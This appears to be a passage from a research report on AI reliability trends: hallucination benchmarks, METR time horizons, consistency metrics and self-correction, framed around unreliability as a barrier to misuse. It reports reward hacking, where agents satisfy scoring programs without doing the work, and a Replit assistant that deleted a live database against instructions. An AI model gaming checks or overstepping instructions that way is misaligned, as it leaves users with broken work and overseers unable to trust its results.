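*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, is the source of the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, while the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 37%. This happened because GPT-5.5 knew more but still guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer. As a model learns more facts, the questions it can't answer become fewer and harder, but its hallucination rate stays high if it keeps guessing at them.

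GPT-5.5 does give more wrong answers than its rivals, though. Claude Opus 4.7 answered noticeably fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but gave about half as many wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave almost as many correct answers as GPT-5.5 and 15 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* also reports that GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its peers, but also more wrong ones, and less often responded that it didn't know.

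A model can also have a very low hallucination rate without being very capable. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's published list, at 1%. This tiny model almost never gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one. Models of quite different ages and sizes also had low rates when the benchmark launched. Artificial Analysis (2025) found the lowest, 28%, in Claude 4.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, and Jackson and colleagues put Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, among those with low accuracy and low hallucination rates.

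The last column of the table matters most for someone who can't check answers, because it gives the chance that an answer is false when the model does answer. It was about one in two for the most accurate models of late 2025. A year later it was about one in four for Claude Fable 5.1 and one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. The best net score rose at a similar pace. When the benchmark launched, only three models scored above zero. Days later, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a new leader at 13. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September, held by GPT-6 Astra.

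The test changed in October 2026. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, and by 0.6 points for the median model, so the old and new figures are roughly comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 1.1 with 48 on 27 October, but by the start of November Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score was no higher than the 46 of third-placed Fable 5.1, so it got fewer than half of the questions right.

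Google's two models show how far abstention can reduce wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gave no full answer to over a third of the questions and a wrong answer to only one in twenty. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction from Google's. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate nearly doubled while the share of wrong answers barely changed, because Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly and guessed more often at the rest.

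A mainstream ranking now uses the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues proposed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's general index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Under those weights, a model that gets 60% of questions right and none wrong would gain from another guess only if it had more than about a 56% chance of being right. It is too early to know whether developers will respond, since the weights date from October 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon's results came out days later.

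AA-Omniscience tests models without web access, although many products can search the web. It also scores a wrong answer the same whether the model labels it as a guess or states it as fact, even though the label would warn a careful user.

### Long answers with cited sources

People also use models for long answers with many claims, where errors are harder to count. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions for testing such answers: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model read the answers and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, for a total of three turns. To limit costs, the team ran all 200 programming questions but only 100 from each of the other three fields.

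The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge, built on a small GPT-5 model, then sampled up to five claims from each answer, searched for the sources and read their full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or missing, or if the source didn't support the claim. In programming, it marked a whole answer as hallucinated if the code used a package or function that doesn't exist. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim, so small differences between models on that second measure mean little.

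| Hallucination rate | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These were the best closed models in the study when Fan and colleagues published it in February 2026. The rates are much higher than on short questions, partly because a true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Even so, nearly a third of the claims from the best system failed the check.

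Web search reduced bad sources by a larger proportion than it reduced claims the sources didn't support. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad source from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Fan and colleagues think one reason so many claims remained unsupported is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain why Claude's claims matched their sources more often with search.

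The errors that remain after a search are therefore mostly the kind that is harder to notice. A reader can expose an invented source in a minute by looking it up, but must read a real source on the right topic closely to find that it doesn't contain the claim.

Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the three fields that required citations, the hallucination rate rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. The model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, so it works from a text that includes its earlier mistakes, as in Sinha and colleagues' running totals. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

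In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about obscure real ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate about the obscure ones. The team's explanation, which resembles the theory of guessing, is that an invented title doesn't appear in the training text, while an obscure one appears just enough to give a guess some chance of being right.

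### Whether reasoning raises hallucination

The dispute that began with o3 over whether reasoning increases factual errors hasn't settled, and results differ by test. In HalluHard, reasoning lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning version did about one percentage point worse than its non-reasoning version.

Increasing reasoning effort did not reliably lower hallucination rates. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. But it wrote longer answers at high effort, so the judge examined 1,454 claims instead of 1,184, and the number of false claims in that sample rose from about 547 to about 651 even though the rate fell slightly. OpenAI had described the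 same pattern in o3, which made more false claims because it made more claims overall.

Reasoning also changes how often a model abstains, and here too the direction varies. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning reduced abstention. On their own short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

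BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, provides the clearest recent evidence that more reasoning can make models less reliable. One asks how switching a company's code from tabs to spaces will affect customer retention. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 pushed back on roughly 45% of these questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power to reason, did so on only about 35%. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, who runs the test, thinks that reasoning models often spend the extra time finding a rationale for the nonsense. He speculates that the later stages of training make the difference.

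However, *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds whose true state the testers know. On its hardest subset of grid-world tasks, o3, the model that caused alarm in 2025, had the lowest average hallucination rate of any model, at 15.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated slightly less with reasoning (17.8% and 17.9%) than without it (19.5% and 20.0%).

The two sets of results may be compatible. Reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer from the information it has, as in a grid world, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. Artificial Analysis' October 2026 results fit this explanation. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 50% and 58% of the knowledge questions, respectively. When a model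 lacks the knowledge to answer, it can use the extra reasoning steps either to recognize that or to justify a guess, and which it does seems to depend on how the developer trained it. If so, the 2025 rise in errors was specific to particular models, and a developer's training choices could cause another.

### Which errors are falling

Errors about well-documented facts have fallen furthest. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 models lowered the hallucination rate to around 1% without web search on LongFact, which tests long answers about widely covered topics. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy. About 3% of that test's reference answers may be faulty, so there is little room left to improve.

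Models also now give fewer wrong answers to expert questions from memory, though the improvement varies by developer. Larger and newer models do better on long cited answers too. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 by 13 points without reasoning and by 11 with it, and within each family the largest model hallucinated least. Open-weight models did worse in HalluHard. Without search, Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and the two DeepSeek versions hallucinated on 76% to 80% of claims, compared with 54% to 62% for the flagship closed models of early 2026. Fan and colleagues didn't test the open-weight models with search because the services they used don't offer it, but someone who downloads such a model can connect it to a search tool.

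Two kinds of error have been harder to reduce: claims that go beyond what the cited source supports, and wrong answers about obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues expect better search and more computing power to reduce the unsupported claims, but they consider obscure facts inherently difficult because new ones keep appearing. Their figures date from February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models behind them more than once, so the error rates are probably out of date, though the order of difficulty may still hold.

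The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions it could answer with web search, 76.4% from memory and 46.1% on questions about images. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* compares HalluHard's results with a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate. His claim is nearly right for the widely covered topics in LongFact but badly wrong for HalluHard's research questions.

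For misuse, where models still make errors matters more than their average error rate. The facts that models now get right almost every time are mostly ones a search engine would also find, so accuracy there gives a misuser little extra help. Models could help more with information that is scattered, technical or rarely written down, but that is where errors persist. The fall in general hallucination rates therefore overstates how quickly factual errors are disappearing as a barrier to misuse.

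Abstention can reduce the protection that unreliability gives against misuse, even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a job needs ten separate facts, each as hard as an AA-Omniscience question, and errors are independent. The chance of getting all ten right from memory is about 0.4% with GPT-5.5 and 0.5% with Gemini 4 Carbon. But the chance of getting no wrong answers, with abstentions allowed, is about 1% with GPT-5.5 and about 60% with Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone using Gemini 4 Carbon would usually have only gaps to fill from other sources, while someone using GPT-5.5 would almost always have at least one false fact and no sign of which it was.

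## Trends in finishing long tasks

A model can know everything a job requires and still fail to finish it. Time horizons are the most widely cited measure of how well agents handle long tasks. METR's estimates have grown from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about a working week for the best models of autumn 2026. But these figures are for 50% success on tidy software tasks. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter, and on the everyday work of AI companies they may still be only minutes long.

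### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that need no outside context and that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task that takes a person about eight hours, which is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run faster without breaking any of its functions. The easiest tasks take a few seconds, and the hardest in the suite that METR used until November 2026 take about 30 hours.

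METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

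Next, METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. These roughly 1,000 runs give a success rate for tasks of every length. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve when task length is on a logarithmic scale. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β),

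where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 1, the agent would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The smaller β is, the flatter the curve, and the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% one.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR also warns that its human times are for people new to the project. Someone who already knows the project would need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do everything a company's own engineer does in two hours.

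A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A user whose tasks all came from the reliable third would rarely see the model fail.

### From minutes to a working week

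| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR's original paper put the doubling time of models' horizons at about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those released since 2023 and about 196 days for those released since 2019. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. The recent doubling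 time was therefore probably a little longer than 89 days.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its estimates still relied mainly on tasks that took its contractors eight hours or less. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

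METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

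The new figures roughly continue the old trend. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 16-hour horizon would have grown to about 45 hours by early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is weak evidence because the March figure was only a lower bound. Still, progress was faster than at least one published forecast. In April, Lee assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected models to manage week-long tasks some time in 2027.

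### How firm the figures are

Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours. The intervals widen when a model starts to solve the hardest tasks, because no harder tasks remain to measure the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours, METR's figure before the March correction, to about eight or 20.

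Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a task that takes a month of full-time work costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do such a task.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the workers METR timed were systematically fast or slow. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still change if METR used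 stronger workers for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check this.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for a machine, as Marcus argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* soon after the chart appeared in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian have since tested this objection on METR's data. In their analysis, difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily with human time. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly in the easier range, so steady doublings since then may represent faster progress than the chart suggests.

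#### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. His objections vary in strength and concern METR's original paper, which used 170 tasks.

METR listed ways its tasks are easier than real ones. They involve no opponents or colleagues and few resource limits, their surroundings rarely change on their own, and a single mistake seldom carries a penalty. METR also rated how messy each task was, and Witkin points out that none of the models tested by then, the newest from early 2025, completed more than 30% of the messier half. Newer models have surely passed that mark, but even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness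 and none scored above 8, while METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

For misuse, the most important gaps in METR's tasks are the lack of opponents and of penalties for mistakes. A fraudster or an intruder faces people who are trying to stop them, and one mistake can expose the whole operation. METR's horizons therefore probably overstate the length of the misuse tasks an agent could complete at the same success rate, though we can't tell by how much from these tasks alone. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

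Witkin also doubts METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. METR used 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks that make up most of the chart's middle and upper range, about three per task, and recruited the workers mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, but also offered bonuses for finishing quickly. If the workers were slower than typical professionals, the horizons are too long, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the doubling time would hardly change.

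His point about leaked answers is harder to dismiss. About a third of the tasks in the collection from which METR took those 97 have public solutions, and models have probably seen some of those solutions in training. Newer models may have seen more of them and may remember them better. If so, leaks could steepen the trend as well as raise the horizons. The longer tasks of November 2026 may reduce this problem if their solutions have stayed private.

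#### Runs in which a model cheats

An agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs where this may have happened, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR decides the score.

METR's estimate of an agent's time horizon can depend heavily on how it scores cheating. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length an agent completes 40% of runs honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the other 40%. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if METR drops the cheating runs. On a curve as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, counting cheating as success instead of failure would make the 50% horizon four times longer.

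Counting cheating as failure better reflects what a user gains, because a program that only passes its tests doesn't help someone who wants working software. But it can understate ability, since the agent might have done the task properly if the shortcut had been unavailable. A misuser who relies on automatic tests may be unable to tell a cheating run from a success.

### The 80% horizon

Horizons at 80% success have also grown quickly, but from a much lower level. In the table, the figures for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's older set of tasks, and the rest come from the set it introduced in January 2026. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collected the figures for o3 and GPT-5.

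| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, before the March correction | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | 0.25 or less |

If agents had a constant risk of failure per minute of work, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.32 for every model. The actual ratio was lower for all of them, and it fell through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. New models apparently learned to finish some long tasks while still failing at a number of short ones.

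Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests one possible reason. If tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, a model that becomes good at them will quickly reach an 80% horizon of about half an hour. Progress would then slow where tasks start to get harder. In 2025, the best 80% horizons stayed between 20 minutes and about half an hour.

The 80% horizon then jumped to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's reading of METR's chart in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. In about a year, from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 50% horizon at least tenfold. This fits METR's view that the two follow very similar trends, although they can diverge over shorter periods.

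Even 80% success is a low bar for a user who needs dependable results. Extending METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to stricter requirements gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and about two minutes at 95%. If the model had the same 50% horizon but a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per minute of task length, those horizons would have been 44 and 21 minutes. So someone who needed a 95% chance of success and couldn't check the result could have relied on the model only for tasks of about two minutes, even though its 50% horizon was nearly five hours.

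These estimates extrapolate the curve well beyond the data. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

The gap also determines how long the 80% horizon takes to reach the current 50% horizon, as in Ord's calculation. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a ratio of 0.32 means a delay of about six months, and a ratio of 0.09 means about a year. In one case, the actual delay was about seven months. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon longer than that when METR tested it in March 2026.

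### Reliability measured apart from ability

An erratic agent with an 80% success rate might complete each task in four out of five runs, while an uneven agent with the same rate might always complete 80% of tasks and never complete the rest. Both look the same on METR's curve. Rabanser and colleagues designed measures that distinguish them, using categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They released the work in February 2026 and later published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

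One measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. The erratic agent scores 0.36 and the uneven one scores 1. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, because the measure is designed to exclude ability. Other consistency measures compare an agent's actions, their order, and the time and money spent from run to run.

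The robustness score is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its original success rate, capped at 1. The changes are tool timeouts, renamed or reordered data, and reworded instructions. An agent that completes 75% of tasks with the original wording and 60% after rewording scores 0.8.

Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Its main measure is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and always claims to be certain of success, it scores 0.8. If it always gives its confidence as 80%, it scores 0.84. If it gives a confidence of 1 on every task it completes and 0 on every task it fails, it scores 1.

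The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety separately, by how often an agent breaks its rules and how bad the consequences are, because an average could hide a rare disaster. They cite an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

One study tested 15 models released over 24 months on assistance and customer-service benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but the overall reliability score hardly improved, and the leading companies' models scored similarly. Consistency and predictability needed the most improvement.

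This result means that users can't predict much better than they could two years earlier which runs will fail, even if agents now fail less often. Accuracy and reliability are scored separately here, so an agent that goes from 40% to 80% success fails a third as often but can keep the same reliability score. The difficulty of predicting failures matters most to novices who can't judge the output, because an agent that correctly flagged its likely failures would warn them off the bad runs, much as abstention warns a user about missing facts. A barrier that depends on a novice trusting a wrong result may have weakened less than accuracy figures suggest.

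The finding covers only two kinds of work, and the study predates the models of autumn 2026. Results on METR's software tasks are more favourable. GPT-5 got the same result on every run for about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, which implies an outcome consistency of at least 0.67 on those tasks. The team also chose to weight the three parts of the score equally, and it advises users to look at the measures that matter for their own purpose.

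Kapoor, one of the researchers, commented on METR's update in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

Since September 2026, outsiders have been able to compare the chart with AI companies' internal data. OpenAI published how often its researchers' agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths, Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to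 eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. He derives these longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points.

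The figures aren't directly comparable. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools can fail. Naam raised OpenAI's 80% figure to allow for both, and reports that reasonable alternatives don't change his overall conclusions. The human times also differ because METR times a skilled newcomer, and an expert in the same field may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI specialist 16 minutes could therefore count as nearly three hours on METR's scale.

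Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, the benchmark horizons would still be about three to four times too long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is a delay of six or seven months, which barely conflicts with the benchmark trend. But ten is the top of the range, so the delay could be longer.

The more serious disagreement is about the rate of improvement. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap is widening. The published success rates give this argument some support. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through OpenAI's two results for March, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, if the results are treated as applying to tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The newer results give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon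 of about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore grew to more than two and a half times its earlier length, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter.

Two results are a weak basis for a curve, and both are below 50%, so the 80% figures are extrapolations. The new 80% estimate happens to match Naam's, although his includes an upward adjustment. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Success rates would understate progress if staff began delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents do well and avoided the rest.

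The same pattern appeared in METR's own data during 2025, when 50% horizons rose quickly while 80% horizons stayed flat. The 80% horizon then increased several-fold within months, and OpenAI's could do the same. Naam's evidence covers only a few months at one company, because Google has published data for a single period.

Models do no better on other tests of everyday work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index. That kind of standard is stricter than a program that checks whether code runs. METR has likewise found that agents' success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

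Unreliable agents can still be valuable to people who can check their work. OpenAI (2026) reported in September that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of its staff. By October, the median researcher was using about $2,400 of agent time a day at customer prices. In an OpenAI survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's people for three months to keep their agents, even though most tasks of more than two hours still failed.

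Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models and 72% at answering technical questions, but 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for running models. These differences are larger than the gains that the agents made on longer tasks between March and November. An average horizon, even one measured on real work, is therefore a poor predictor of when agents will become reliable at a particular kind of misuse.

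## Whether models catch their own mistakes

An agent that works for hours will make mistakes, so its chance of finishing depends on whether it catches them. Self-verification, in which a model checks its own work and repairs errors without human help, takes several separate abilities. Suppose a model enters a yearly insurance bill as a monthly one in a household budget spreadsheet. It has to notice that the total looks wrong, find the faulty cell, and fix it without breaking a correct one. If it can't, it should report that the total may be wrong.

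If a model notices a share d of its errors, locates a share l of the ones it notices, and repairs a share f of the ones it locates, the share of errors it removes is

r = d × l × f.

If a model detects 70% of its errors, locates 70% of those it detects, and fixes 90% of those it locates, it removes only 44% of its errors. A tool that pointed out every error and its position would raise that to 90%. In a 100-step job with a 1% chance of error at each step, the tool would raise the chance of a flawless result from 57% to 90%. Honest reporting doesn't remove errors, but it lets the user know which results to distrust.

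### Early results

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no outside feedback. Models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems, and their results sometimes got worse after the review.

Review can backfire because it also puts right answers at risk. Let a be a model's accuracy before the review, c the share of wrong answers it puts right, and b the share of right answers it spoils. Accuracy then changes by (1 − a)c − ab, so review helps only if

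c/b > a/(1 − a).

A model with 60% accuracy has to be at least 1.5 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or reviewing its answers will lower its accuracy. The required ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy, so careless review lowers accuracy more as models get better at a task.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen et al., 2024) found that models could often repair a faulty chain of reasoning once someone showed them where it went wrong. Their weakness was in noticing and locating the error. This helps explain why the accidental barrier affected novices most, since they, unlike experts, couldn't point to the bad step and get a correct answer.

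### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A model attempts many problems, and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models are now trained this way. This training should favour self-checking even if nobody teaches it directly, because a model that catches a mistake halfway through a problem can still earn the reward.

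Two papers from June 2025 give different impressions of how well models had learned to correct their own mistakes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the intermediate reasoning of several open-weight models. The models often recovered within the same answer, sometimes acknowledging the error and sometimes returning to correct reasoning without mentioning it. Models without special training in long reasoning did this too, so Silver and colleagues suggest that reasoning models amplify an existing ability.

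*Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account, in which models mostly reason in a straight line, so early errors spread unchecked through later steps. The "aha moments" in which a model spots its own mistake were promising but isolated, and reinforcement learning had not made them reliable.

Both accounts could be right. A planted error may stand out because the model might never have written it. A model's own error seemed plausible enough for the model to write, and the model then judges it with the same knowledge that produced it. Sinha and colleagues also planted errors, putting wrong totals into conversation histories, and these barely affected reasoning models. In HalluHard, the errors were the models' own, and some wrong references came back in later turns. People who misuse AI encounter the model's own errors, so experiments with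 planted ones probably overstate how far self-correction has weakened unreliability as a barrier to misuse.

### Answers that change under challenge

A model that reviews its work also has to leave correct answers alone. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested this on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They made each model write an argument for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again. They left out remarks such as "I think you're wrong" so that any change of answer would come from the argument rather than social pressure.

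In a second version, they told the model it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The table gives the share of right answers each model abandoned.

| Model | Argument without a named author | Argument attributed to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
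| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

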